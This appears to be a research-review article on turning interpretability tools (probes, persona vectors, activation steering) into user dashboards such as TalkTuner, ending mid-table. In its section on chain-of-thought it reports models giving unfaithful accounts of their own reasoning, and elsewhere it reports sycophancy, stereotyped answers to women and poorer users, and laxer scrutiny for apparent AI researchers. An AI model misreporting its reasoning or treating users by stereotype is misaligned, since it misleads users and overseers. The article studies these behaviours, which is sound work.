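# Turning Mechanistic Interpretability into Transparency and Control for Users of Large Language Models

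## How a model's internals are read and altered, and what users would gain

Mechanistic interpretability studies the numbers a neural network computes between its input and its output, whereas most testing of AI systems looks at the input and output themselves. The field mainly studies large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and researchers built its tools for one another. Since 2023, a few groups have tried to give ordinary users some of those tools, as gauges that show what a chatbot has inferred about them or as sliders that change the way it responds. Users should then be able to see better what the system is doing and change it.

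Most of these interfaces rely on two short calculations, one that reads a model's internal state and one that alters it. Both need only multiplication and addition, but interpreting the results is much harder than doing the calculations.

### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It predicts the next token from all the earlier ones, appends it, and repeats until the reply is complete. Inside the model, each token position has a list of numbers that passes through a stack of layers, and each layer changes the list a little. The list at a given layer and position is called an activation. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model common in this research, each activation has 4,096 numbers and there are 32 layers, so even a short exchange produces millions of numbers.

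The layers add to the list; they do not overwrite it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, write the step roughly like this:

state after a layer = state before it + attention output + MLP output

Attention brings in information from other positions in the text. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position by itself. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. At any layer, it equals the token's starting values plus everything the layers have added so far. Someone who wants to interfere can also add to this total, and the later layers will process the addition much as if an earlier layer had made it.

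Each number in the list tends to respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers usually can't read a trait such as politeness from a single number. They look instead for directions. A direction is a fixed pattern of change across all the numbers at once, with some rising and others falling by different amounts, along which a concept or trait varies.

### Do concepts really lie along directions?

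Many concepts correspond to directions in a model's internal activations. The idea goes back to word embeddings, the lists of numbers that earlier language models assigned to single words. In 2013, researchers found that subtracting "queen" from "king" gave about the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects later reports of directions for many concepts, including the sentiment of film reviews, the latitude and longitude of places, political leaning, truthfulness, refusal and sycophancy (a chatbot's habit of telling people what they want to hear).

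The same survey also gives reasons for caution. It distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, that models represent everything along straight directions, from a weak one, that they represent some things this way. The strong version is false, because some models arrange the days of the week on a circle. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, so it gives little reason to assume that the next concept will lie along a straight direction. Even classic results can be fragile. One well-known set of word embeddings scored 75% on the usual analogy test but below 30% on a larger one.

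In a small model trained on moves in the board game Othello, researchers tried to read from the activations whether a square held a black or a white piece, and were right 62 to 75% of the time. When they tried to read whether the piece was "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, accuracy reached 99%. The activations had contained the information all along, in categories the researchers had not thought of. An interface for the public has to use categories the public understands, and a model's activations may not vary along those categories. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about a direction has a definite meaning only for a stated model, place in the model, definition of the concept and set of test data. A designer who switches to a new model therefore has to find and test the directions again.

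### Two ways to find a direction

One method is to train a linear probe, a simple classifier. The researcher gathers texts with known labels, such as conversations with users whose age group is recorded, runs them through the model and stores the activations. The probe then learns one weight for each number in the activation, plus a constant, so that the weighted sum is high for one label and low for the other. Together, the weights form a direction in the space of activations.

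The other method takes a difference of averages. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) describe it in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* for behavioural traits such as empathy and sycophancy. They had one language model write five pairs of system prompts, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before a conversation starts. One prompt in each pair demanded the trait and the other its opposite. The same model wrote 40 questions likely to bring the trait out. The model under study answered every question under every prompt, producing 400 replies per trait. Another model then judged the replies, and the researchers discarded those that did not show the trait or its opposite as prompted. They averaged the activations over each remaining reply, averaged again within the trait group and the opposite group, and subtracted one group's average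 from the other's to get a persona vector. In their earlier *Neural Transparency* (2025), they prefer this method to a probe for a practical reason, because a probe needs extensive data collection and a round of training, while a difference of averages needs a smaller dataset and no training.

Suppose activations had only two numbers, and averaged (5, 3) over replies that show the trait and (5, 1) over replies that show its opposite. Subtracting gives the trait vector v = (0, 2). A probe trained on the same replies might learn the weights (0, 1) and a cut-off at 2, which means it ignores the first number and checks whether the second is above 2. Here the two methods agree on the direction. With thousands of numbers they often differ somewhat, because training fits the probe to separate the labelled groups as well as possible, while subtraction uses only the groups' averages.

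### Reading and steering

Reading means projecting an activation onto the direction. Take an activation a = (3, 4). The score that Karny and colleagues show to users is

score = a·v / ‖v‖²

where a·v multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and ‖v‖² does the same for v with itself. Here a·v = 3×0 + 4×2 = 8 and ‖v‖² = 0×0 + 2×2 = 4, so the score is 2. In words, the activation contains two helpings of the trait vector. Dividing by ‖v‖² is what puts the result in helpings, and it makes scores for different traits easier to compare when their vectors differ in length. Karny and colleagues take the activation at the last token of the user's message, so the score is ready before the reply begins.

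Steering goes the other way. It adds a multiple of the direction to the activation while the model is writing:

new a = a + αv

The number α is the steering strength. With α = 1, the activation (3, 4) becomes (3, 6), and its score rises by 1 to 12/4 = 3. Adding αv to any activation raises its score by exactly α.

If a gauge and a slider use the same direction at the same place in the model, algebra guarantees that moving the slider will move the gauge, so that movement proves nothing about the model. Only an experiment can show whether the words of the reply also change, and whether they change as the label describes, because that depends on what the later layers do with the altered activation.

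In the same example, the activation (300, 4) also scores 2, because the part of an activation at right angles to the direction does not affect the score, however large it is.

Experiments on a large commercial model suggest that reading and altering its internals can work together. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5 at Anthropic, which makes the model. They had it write short stories in which a character feels a named emotion, averaged the activations for each emotion and subtracted the average across emotions, which gave 171 directions. To check that the directions responded to more than vocabulary, they gave the model a sentence about taking Tylenol for back pain and changed only the dose. The readings shifted as the dose went from safe to dangerous.

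The researchers then tested whether steering changes the model's preferences. The model chose between pairs of activities from a list of 64, and the researchers used its choices to give each activity a chess-style rating. Activities that scored high on the "blissful" direction tended to have high ratings (a correlation of 0.71), and those that scored high on "hostile" tended to have low ones (−0.74). Next, the researchers added an emotion direction while the model processed half of the activities. Adding "blissful" raised the ratings of those activities by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. Across the 35 emotions tested, the more closely an emotion's reading had tracked the ratings, the further steering tended to move them (a correlation of 0.85). The steering strength was 0.5, which in this study means half the usual length of an activation at that layer. It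 cannot be compared with the α of 1 above, and a slider set to "0.5" may have a small effect in one product and a large effect in another.

How much of this is about emotion is still disputed. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) repeated the story procedure with plain word vectors, which give each word the same numbers in every context. Directions built only from the names of the emotions separated the stories fairly well, scoring 0.75 to 0.80 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Directions built from stories scored 0.04 to 0.13 higher. Much of what looked like a grasp of emotional concepts could therefore be obtained from word associations alone. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) adds that the directions may instead represent the kind of situation the model is processing, in which case a display of 171 emotions would show only the part of the situation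 that lines up with those emotions.

The steering result is stronger evidence than decoding because two objections to probes don't apply to it. As Barez and colleagues explain in their survey, an accurate probe may be detecting something that merely correlates with the property, or the property may be present in the activation but unused by any later layer. An accurate probe for a user's age shows that the age can be worked out from the activations, but not that the model treats older users differently.

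### The case for a dashboard

The best-known argument for showing such readings to the public is older than most of the experiments. Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg, specialists in data visualisation at Harvard, point out that cars have fuel gauges and ovens have thermometers, and that people use both machines more safely because they know what is going on inside. A chatbot offers only its text, so Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *The System Model and the User Model*, proposed a real-time dashboard next to the conversation. They suggested that two kinds of information would be useful almost everywhere.

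One is the user model, the language model's internal representation of the person it is talking to. Their example comes from Portuguese, which often forces a speaker to choose a gender for the person addressed. In a conversation about clothes for a formal event, ChatGPT used masculine forms until the user mentioned a dress, then switched to feminine ones. An English speaker would have seen no sign of the switch. They point out that a 53-year-old living in London would want to know if the fashion advice on the screen was meant for a teenager in Cleveland, and this matters more with medical or legal questions.

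The other is the system model, the language model's internal representation of itself and its own behaviour. This might include whether it is writing fiction or reporting facts, or whether something like deception is active. The definition is deliberately loose and doesn't imply that the model is conscious. The trait display by Karny and colleagues is an attempt to show a system model in this sense.

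In 2023 this was still a conjecture, "tentative and untested" in the words of the paper that proposed it. The paper included no user studies and did not identify either model in any large system. Its argument was that a few important quantities might help users even if they were unstable and there was no full account of the network's workings. A Tesla's screen shows the cars that its sensors detect, and at a stop light those cars sometimes jump between lanes. Drivers find this jarring, but they learn from it how far to trust the sensors. Similarly, a chatbot's display that wavers between "adult" and "child" could prompt the user to clarify which is correct.

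*Dashboards for AI* (Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) restates their earlier argument, now with a prototype from their own laboratory. The prototype, TalkTuner, shows users a chatbot's inferences about them and lets users change those inferences. The essay emphasizes control more than the earlier version did. It compares the dashboard to the artificial horizon and the altimeter, which made aircraft easier to fly as well as to monitor, and suggests that common gauges might one day support common limits, as speedometers support speed limits.

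Both essays address objections. A malicious user could watch the gauges to learn faster how to push a chatbot into bad behaviour. The essays argue, mostly by analogy with the speedometer, that the benefits outweigh this risk. Some readings might be accurate but unwelcome. A programmer may not enjoy seeing an estimate of their skill, and an inferred gender can be useful for clothing advice but offensive elsewhere. To choose what to show, the essays borrow an old test for speech ("Is it true? Is it necessary? Is it kind?"), though even the first question is hard to answer.

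Some evidence suggests that users would benefit from help. In the 2025 study by Karny and colleagues, people who designed their own chatbots misjudged how strongly the model would express eleven of the fifteen traits that the researchers could analyse. The researchers compared these predictions with their own activation scores, so the finding depends on how accurate those scores are.

### Why not just ask the model?

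A chatbot can already describe itself, and many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Users still need measurements of the model's internals because this text is not reliable.

A model's written reasoning is only partly reliable. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which researchers inserted a suggested answer into the prompt. The models usually adopted it, then wrote out reasoning that led to it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Both models date from early 2025, and the paper cites a warning that tests of this kind can exaggerate the problem. The paper also describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model combined a memorised shortcut for numbers of about that size with a calculation, but when asked how it got the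 answer, it described the school method of adding digit by digit and carrying the one.

One reason to expect such mismatches is that an explanation given after the fact is a new computation, which starts from the answer already on the page. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) argues that nothing ensures this second computation uses what produced the answer. Reports such as "I'm uncertain" have a similar weakness. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) found that a change of framing altered what models reported about their own state, although the state, as the experimenters had fixed it, stayed the same.

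Visible reasoning is more trustworthy when the task is hard. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) notes earlier findings that reasoning tends to be faithful if the model needs it to get the answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found a difference between easy and hard tasks in the model's activations. On easy recall questions, a probe could read the final answer from the activations long before the written reasoning revealed it, and the model kept writing out reasoning anyway. On difficult science questions, the reasoning looked genuine. The model also backtracked almost only where the probe showed a real shift.

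After-the-fact explanations also have some value. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) gave models' explanations to other models, which then predicted what the first models would do in altered versions of a question. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. Some explanations were still badly misleading. In one dilemma about whether a car should swerve, swapping the pedestrians' genders led a model to act against the reasons it had given.

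The alternative is still unproven. The survey by Barez and colleagues reports an experiment in which AI agents tried to predict how a model would behave if circumstances changed. Agents with tools for reading activations did no better than agents with only the transcript. The experiment did not test people or dashboards, but anyone who proposes a gauge still has to show that it gives users information they could not get by reading the chat.

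### From seeing to changing

In *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs*, Liao and Vaughan (2023) draw on research into how people use computers. They define transparency as giving the people concerned an appropriate understanding of what a system can do, how it works and how to control its output. By that definition, accurate numbers that nobody can use do not provide transparency. They report from earlier studies that transparency without control frustrates users, and that users cannot control a system effectively without transparency. They also relay a warning that information people cannot act on may give them a false sense of power, and with it a sense of responsibility for things they cannot influence.

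Transparency can also lead users to trust a model too much. Product makers like transparency because they expect it to increase trust, while Liao and Vaughan want it to produce the right amount, which means less trust when a system is unreliable. But many studies have found that explanations make people more likely to follow wrong AI advice.

Together with the arithmetic above, this gives four conditions that must all hold for such an interface to work. For example, the dashboard might label the 53-year-old in London "probably a teenager" and offer a control to correct it.

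The gauge must be valid. The model's activations have to contain an estimate of age, the gauge has to measure that estimate rather than something correlated with it, such as slang, and the estimate should affect the advice. An invalid gauge leaves the user worse off than having no gauge. Karny and colleagues call a display that shows low toxicity while the model behaves toxically "actively misleading".

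Users must interpret the reading correctly. A bar at 70% could mean that the model's estimate is 70% certain or that the signal is stronger than in 70% of conversations, and most people will not ask which. They could also mistake the reading for a fact about themselves or a guarantee about the next reply.

Users must be able to act on a reading of a model's internals, which requires a control and some idea of when to move it and in which direction. Correcting a wrong age is easy, but it is much less clear what a person should do on learning that a chatbot's sycophancy is 1.8.

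Finally, the action must have the intended effect. Setting the age to 53 should change the clothes the chatbot suggests without changing its grammar, its facts or its estimate of the user's income. Reading the model's internals accurately does not ensure this. Barez and colleagues stress in their survey that researchers may confirm a mechanism's causal role and still not gain reliable control over the behaviour. Adding one direction can disturb several features at once, and a direction that steers well on one task or model may have little effect on another.

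## Showing users what the model infers about them

Viégas and Wattenberg, with Yida Chen and other colleagues, published TalkTuner, the prototype of their dashboard, in 2024. It runs on LLaMa2Chat-13B, a chatbot Meta released in 2023, and its panel covers the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. The chatbot is weak by today's standards, but TalkTuner combines a gauge, a control and a study with real users, which makes it possible to check each link between them.

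### How the gauges and pins work

Chat logs rarely record who the user was, so the TalkTuner team got labelled conversations for its probes by having two language models, GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat itself, play users of a given kind, such as an older adult or someone with little money. This produced roughly 3,000 to 4,500 conversations per attribute. Age has four values, from child to older adult; education and socioeconomic status have three each; and gender has two. *Demo of our TalkTuner system* reports that the team included non-binary users at first but dropped the category because the invented conversations confused being non-binary with sexual orientation. TalkTuner will therefore show a non-binary user the wrong gender, whatever the model has inferred.

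After each turn, the system adds the unfinished sentence "I think the age of this user is" to a hidden copy of the conversation. It takes the activation at the end of that sentence, where the model is about to name an age, and gives it to the probes. A linear probe usually converts its weighted sum s to a percentage with the formula 1/(1 + e^−s), so s = 0 becomes 50% and s = 2 becomes 88%. The panel displays these percentages.

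The percentage is the probe's confidence, which may be higher than the chatbot's own. If the panel shows 88% for "older adult", the activations are much like those from conversations in which a language model played an older adult.

Each value has a pin beside it. A user who pins "female" tells the system to treat them as a woman from then on, and can regenerate the last answer. Pinning a value steers the model's activations at several layers, using a probe's weights for that value as the direction and a number N as the strength. The text of the conversation stays the same. As the team increased N while steering towards "upper class", the chatbot recommended increasingly expensive New York apartments and cars.

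### Why the gauge and the pin need different directions

The gauge and the pin use separate weights because, when the team tried one set for both, the probes that were best at reading the model's inferences were not the best at steering its replies. For the pin, the team trained a second set, called control probes, on activations from the end of the user's own message, without the unfinished sentence. The control probes classified 91 to 96% of test conversations correctly, slightly fewer than the reading probes' 94 to 98%. But as steering directions, they changed the replies in the intended way in 93 to 100% of tests, against 80 to 93% for the reading probes.

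The likely reason is that the model is about to do something different at each place. After "I think the age of this user is", it is about to produce a word for an age, so the direction that separates old from young there may mainly make words such as "elderly" more likely. At the end of the user's message, the model is about to answer, so information about age is more likely to be in the form that later layers use to write the reply.

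A probe can read an attribute accurately and still be useless for steering. Suppose, as a made-up example, that an activation has two numbers. The first records the user's age group without error, but no later layer uses it. The second tracks the age group less accurately, and later layers use it to set how simple the reply's language is. A probe trained for accuracy will put all its weight on the first number, giving the direction (1, 0). It will classify every user correctly, but adding any multiple of that direction to the activation won't change the reply. The direction (0, 1) would misclassify some users, but adding it would change the reply. This happens because a probe is trained to find information that is present, whether or not the model uses it, and steering works only through information the model uses. In LLaMa2Chat the two kinds of information overlap a good deal, since even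 the reading probes steered successfully at least 80% of the time.

*Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a more pronounced version of the same problem with a different tool. The researchers, at the research organisation Transluce, trained a decoder, a second language model that takes in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and answers questions about them, such as what gender Llama has inferred for the user. One version received activations from a single middle layer and another from every layer. Both versions answered about equally well. The researchers then adjusted the activations in small steps until the decoder changed its answer from one gender to the other. Llama's behaviour changed too when they used the all-layer decoder, but hardly changed when they used the middle-layer one. A dashboard built on the middle-layer decoder would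 have shown a successful correction while Llama behaved almost as before.

### What nineteen users made of it

The team tried TalkTuner on 19 people, most of them highly educated. Each used a plain chat interface, one with the gauges, and one with both gauges and pins.

The gauges became more accurate as the conversations went on. After six turns, their accuracy on age, gender and education averaged 78%. In interviews, eight participants said they were surprised that a user model existed or that it was so accurate.

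A fixed guess might have matched the 78% accuracy with these participants. *Inside the Black Box* (Weaver, 2025), an account of the project from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, describes them as students. If all 19 were college-educated adults and about half were women, a panel that always showed "adult", "college" and "female" would be right every time about age and education and about half the time about gender, for an average of about (100 + 100 + 50)/3 = 83%. The gauges improved during conversations, which a fixed guess can't do, so they were evidently responding to something. But a group this uniform is not enough to establish how well they would work for the public.

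The gauges were also correct less often for women (58.6%) than for men (70.4%). Both figures are below the 78% average after six turns, so they must cover a different set of readings. With so few participants, the gap could be partly due to chance. If it is real, the women in the study had more to correct and more reason to distrust the panel.

Participants felt more in control with the full dashboard than with the plain chat, and they liked seeing the model's internal state. In the interviews, seven of the 19 said the dashboard made the chatbot more transparent, nine called it engaging or interesting, and eleven enjoyed it and wanted to use it in future. However, participants filled in questionnaires only after using the plain chat and the full dashboard, which had gauges and pins, and not after using the gauges alone. The higher ratings could come from seeing the inferences, from being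 able to change them, or from the novelty of a panel with moving bars. The study doesn't show whether a display without controls, which would be easier and safer, would also raise ratings.

People learned things about the chatbot by experimenting with the dashboard. The chatbot gave opposite answers to a question about direct flights to Hawaii, depending on the socioeconomic status it was steered towards. Whether a flight exists does not depend on the user's status, though suggesting a cheaper hotel to a poorer traveller might be good advice. When a user who had asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives changed the status to low, the chatbot planned eight days. Participants also noticed that it wrote shorter and less detailed answers for women.

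These comparisons resemble an audit, in which the auditor holds the question fixed, changes one attribute and compares the answers. But steering may push the model further than any real conversation would. The eight-day trip shows what LLaMa2Chat does when someone adds a large multiple of the "lower class" direction. The model may respond differently to a person whose messages merely suggest a low income. Testing this would require comparing the steered answer with the answer to a user who reveals a low income in the chat.

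Participants trusted the chatbot more when the gauges described them accurately, and often trusted it less after discovering stereotyped answers. Liao and Vaughan would count the fall in trust as a success if the chatbot deserved less trust. The rise is harder to defend, because a chatbot that correctly infers that its user is a 22-year-old woman may still give her bad travel advice, and an accurate profile could even make it better at flattering her.

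Being profiled also made some people uneasy. One participant suggested that a person of low socioeconomic status might feel uncomfortable having to select "low" by hand. Weaver quotes another who found "an uncomfortable element" in an AI analysing them behind the screen, and a third who would rather see and adjust a user model than have it work unseen. These views are compatible, because the panel revealed inferences the model was already making. Some participants responded to seeing them by asking for stronger privacy protection.

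Weaver relays an example of a practical concern from the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain, in which a car dealer's chatbot talks casually with a customer and gets a good idea of how much the customer is prepared to spend. A gauge showing that inference would help the customer only if the dealer chose to display it.

### Could the gauge be reading the words instead of the model?

Users' conclusions from the panel are justified only if it displayed the model's inferences. The main evidence that it did was the probes' accuracy, but Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, found that a simple classifier with no access to the model is just as accurate. Garg trained the classifier only on the wording of the team's invented conversations, using the words, pairs of words and short strings of letters that occur in each. The last column shows the accuracy of always guessing the most common value.

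| Attribute | Reading probe | Control probe | Wording alone | Always guessing the most common value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.25 |
| Gender | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Education | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.33 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.33 |

The reading probes do no better than the word counts, within the margin of error, and the control probes do slightly worse. The user's turns alone were enough for the word-count classifier. When Garg trained it on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on LLaMa2Chat's, accuracy fell to between 0.76 and 0.90, so some of the cues were writing patterns of the model that generated the conversations and had little to do with age or class.

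Some probing results pass the same test. In the Othello model, a summary of where players put their pieces, ignoring all the flips, predicts about 81% of squares correctly, while the "mine or yours" probe reaches 98 to 99%. The model must have computed something that the simple summary lacks. TalkTuner's conversations were deliberately scripted to make each attribute obvious, so a probe had almost no room to outperform a simple summary. Garg therefore concludes that the published accuracies cannot establish that LLaMa2Chat has a user model, and leaves open whether it does.

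The steering results fill part of the gap. Adding the control directions changed the apartments, the clothes and the length of the trip, so the later layers respond to them. This shows that LLaMa2Chat can act on such a direction when someone adds it, but not whether it normally acts on its own inference or whether the gauge tracks that inference. Testing either requires conversations in which nobody has planted the attribute.

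Probes trained on explicit cues about the user do much worse on natural conversations. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained probes on prompts that began with such a cue and tested them on three open models of seven or eight billion parameters. On similar prompts, the probes scored 0.98 to 0.99 on a measure that weights every group equally and has a maximum of 1. On natural conversations, they scored 0.39 to 0.43. Part of the drop may come from a change in what the probes were scored against. The natural conversations had no stated attributes, so the researchers used the model's own answers to questions about the user. Probes trained on those answers scored 0.70 to 0.72 on natural conversations, which shows that the model's activations held information about its answers that the probes trained on explicit cues mostly missed.

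*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) scored probes against people's actual attributes. On the Community Alignment Dataset, a collection of conversations, probes on Google's Gemma model beat simple guessing in the later layers for most attributes, but their scores on the same kind of measure generally stayed below 0.3. Ordinary requests may contain little evidence about who is making them. If so, an accurate gauge would often read close to "unknown", a value that TalkTuner's panel does not have.

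### What the model assumes and who the user is

The studies above score probes against either the user's actual attributes or the chatbot's inferences about them. Suppose the chatbot infers that a woman is a man and gives her advice for men. A gauge reading "female" would match her actual gender but misreport the chatbot's inference. That reading would count as a success in TalkTuner's 78%, but for the user it is a serious error because it hides the mistake that the dashboard is meant to reveal.

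Choi and colleagues measure a model's "revealed belief" about a user, their term for an assumption that shows in the model's answers. They add a question to the conversation that does not mention the attribute but whose answer depends on it, and have another language model judge what the answer presupposes. For example, if a user asks where to renew a driver's licence and the chatbot names an office in Tokyo, it has assumed that the user lives in Japan.

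On PRISM, a collection of real conversations with people who also filled in a survey about themselves, the decoder named the user's actual gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% for asking Llama-3.1-8B directly. The decoder matched the model's revealed belief 73% of the time, more often than a probe trained on users' actual genders did. Users' actual attributes, the usual training labels, are therefore the wrong labels for a tool meant to show what the chatbot assumes.

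Revealed beliefs are hard to obtain because the extra question can introduce the assumption it is meant to detect. When the researchers asked Llama to write a story about the user, the main character was almost always female. For the real conversations, they found only two requests that worked, a mock Wikipedia entry and an obituary. Both worked only for gender and only in the smaller of their two models.

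Holmov and colleagues put the question to the model itself. After each of about 58,000 conversations, many of them real and many written to provoke bad behaviour, they gave the model multiple-choice questions about 13 attributes of the user, from gender and income to emotional state and trust in AI. They varied the wording and the order of the options and averaged the probabilities that the model gave to each answer. Then they trained two matrices, A and B, in a setup with two copies of the same model. One copy reads the conversation, and A compresses its activation h from 4,096 numbers to 128:

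v = Ah

The other copy sees only the multiple-choice question. B converts the short list back to full length and adds it to that copy's activation:

new h = h + Bv

Training adjusts A and B until the second copy answers as the model did when given the whole conversation. All the information the second copy gets about the user has to pass through those 128 numbers. The method therefore looks for information that can change what the model says about the user, whereas an ordinary probe can also detect information without this effect. Its weakness is that it relies on the model's answers to direct questions, which may differ from the assumptions behind the model's advice.

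### User models in newer systems

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) provide the best evidence, in *Reading Between the Prompts*, that a gauge could show users something the chat does not. They built 14,000 conversations from templates to control exactly what the user revealed, and ran them on the small open models Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2. In some conversations, the user asked about things with no particular associations, such as bread or watching films, and in others about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits that stereotypes link to one group.

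After six rounds of stereotypically Asian topics, the probe on Gemma classified the user as Asian in 98.8% of conversations, compared with 7.4% after neutral topics. On Llama, the figure rose from 0 to 24.6%. Yet when the user asked "What is my race?" or a similar question, the models named the stereotyped group in no more than 2% of answers for any group. The assumption came out indirectly, such as when Llama was asked for a story about the user at a festival of their own culture and described Korean street food and K-pop.

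The models sometimes inferred a user's gender from stereotypes even when the user had stated a different one. When users stated their gender at the start and then discussed topics associated with another gender, Llama's activations indicated the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of conversations. Stereotyped topics affected Gemma more, and for non-binary users its probe indicated the stereotyped gender more often than the stated one.

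These percentages may be inaccurate. In neutral conversations about age, the readings for Llama and Gemma drifted towards "child", although nothing in the conversation suggested one. The probes were trained on short introductions such as "Hello, I am a 16-year-old", and Holmov and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that such probes work on other kinds of text. The festival story does not depend on a probe. Neither does another of the paper's measures, how strongly the model predicts each group's name as the next word, which also shifted with the stereotypes.

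Asking a model directly what it infers about a user may become less useful as models improve. On the PRISM conversations, Choi and colleagues' decoder for the larger Llama-3.1-70B named the user's gender 47% of the time. When asked directly, the model named it 26% of the time in a free answer and 6% in multiple choice, far worse than the 8B model.

Other researchers have tried to make the readings easier to check. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) restricts a decoder to a small set of readable concepts, so that a person can trace its answer about a user back to them. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) traces the model's output to single neurons. In its test, a user mentions lifting weights at the gym and the model fills in the "gender" field of a Wikipedia infobox. One of the traced neurons responds to the word "gender" in the form, so its activation reflects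 the form more than the user.

TalkTuner remains a prototype. Its project page has a video demonstration, and Weaver, writing in December 2025, describes a version with sliders and a gauge for race. Garg reused its conversations, and Neplenbroek and colleagues reused its steering method. The closest thing to a replication of a gauge is a blog post, *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?*, which reports that age probes trained on conversations from earlier published work were accurate on Llama-3.2 3B. When a different person takes over the conversation without saying so, the inferred age usually changes within about one turn. A gauge could therefore keep up when family members share an account. None of these projects showed a dashboard to new users.

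The most capable models also infer things that TalkTuner does not display. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues point out in *User Awareness in Frontier Models* that coding assistants such as Claude Code put the user's e-mail address directly into the model's input, and that models can identify some authors from their style. When the apparent user is a well-known AI researcher, models including Claude Sonnet 5 can report less confidence about their own behaviour and become less suspicious of potentially harmful requests. The effects vary between models and between people. A panel showing only age, gender, education and class would not reveal that the model had inferred the user's identity.

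### Correcting an inference and removing one

A user who disagrees with a gauge might want the chatbot to assume something else, or to assume nothing. Correction works fairly well in the newer models. When Neplenbroek and colleagues steered towards the user's stated group, the model rated that group most likely in more than 77% of conversations, and in every conversation for many groups, despite the stereotyped topics. The answers also mentioned the stated group more often. When N was too large, the answers broke down, eventually containing only the group's name.

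Users can also type a correction. In conversations without conflicting stereotypes, Llama retained what users had said about themselves more than 90% of the time over six further rounds. A pin is therefore most useful when a stereotype would otherwise override what the user has said, or when the user doesn't want to put the information in writing.

Holmov and colleagues' matrices are better at holding the model's inference about the user to a chosen value. On Llama-3.1-8B, steering through B changed the model's multiple-choice answer about the user to the chosen value in 78% of cases, compared with 21% for ordinary steering of the same size and 13% for a random direction. The advantage was smaller on the other two models. These tests used the same kind of question that the matrices learned from. For advice and stories, the paper has only illustrations, such as a change in a film recommendation.

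The stronger pin changed the target attribute in 78% of cases, but it also changed answers about the other twelve attributes in 37% of cases on average. Someone who corrected the chatbot's inference about their gender might unknowingly have altered its estimate of their income or education, and a panel with four gauges would show only some of these side effects.

Neplenbroek and colleagues tried to make models assume nothing about the user by steering them towards the probes' "no information" class after stereotyped conversations. The models' indirect answers generally mentioned the stereotyped group even more often than before. One possible explanation is that adding a direction for "no information" doesn't remove the direction for "Asian". If the two are at right angles, the score for "Asian" doesn't change.

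Subtracting the trait vector would be more direct. In the earlier example, the activation (3, 4) contained twice the trait vector (0, 2), and subtracting that leaves (3, 0), which has a score of zero. But a score of zero may not mean that the model has inferred nothing about the trait. Holmov and colleagues averaged the 128-number lists over all their conversations and decoded the average as if it represented a user. In all three models, the result was a European man with a middle income, no political leaning, a neutral mood and good intentions, though only the good intentions were decoded with high confidence. They think the mix of conversations probably shaped this default user. On these models, a "forget my gender" button might therefore cause a woman to be represented as probably male.

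## Showing users how the model is likely to behave

TalkTuner's gauges show the user model. Viégas and Wattenberg also wanted a gauge for the system model, the chatbot's representation of itself. Sheer Karny, Anthony Baez and Pat Pataranutaporn at the MIT Media Lab have built two such gauges, each showing how strongly a chatbot leans towards traits such as empathy, toxicity and sycophancy. They tested them on a total of 326 people, compared with the 19 who tried TalkTuner, in two studies that each had a control group.

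### Where persona vectors come from

Both displays use persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2025. Other researchers had already steered models with differences between average activations. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) describes the Anthropic group's contribution as a procedure that starts from a description of the trait in ordinary words. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini then judges how strongly each reply shows the trait. The group checked this judge against human raters and applied the procedure to evil, sycophancy and hallucination.

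The meaning of a persona vector depends on how text reads, because the judge receives only text. The vector for empathy, for example, points from replies that read as cold towards replies that read as warm, and the procedure uses no other standard of empathy.

The usual procedure for finding a trait's direction can also fail on the traits that users would most want a warning about. Zeng and colleagues tried 53 traits on two open models, and one of them, gpt-oss-20b, refused to write any evil replies, which left nothing to average. A vector taken from a fine-tuned variant of the same model worked, so the direction existed even though the procedure had not found it. Karny and colleagues had a milder version of this problem. Llama's refusals left them with too few toxic and sycophantic replies, and the judge misclassified some of the others. They fixed this by generating five replies to every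 question under every prompt and switching to a stronger judge.

### From a vector to a chart

For empathy, the MIT team used one prompt that told the chatbot to respond with compassion and genuine care, and an opposing prompt that told it to be detached and focus only on facts. A typical question was how the chatbot would support a close friend who had just lost a job. The replies give a separate vector for each layer of the model, and the team had to choose one layer to read.

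To choose the layer, the team had a Claude model write new system prompts that expressed each trait at a stated level, such as "empathy at a level of 3 on a scale of 10". They computed the trait score for every prompt at every layer and fitted a straight line between levels and scores. They then used the layer with the highest average R², the share of the variation in scores that the line accounts for.

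| | 2025 system | 2026 system |
|---|---|---|
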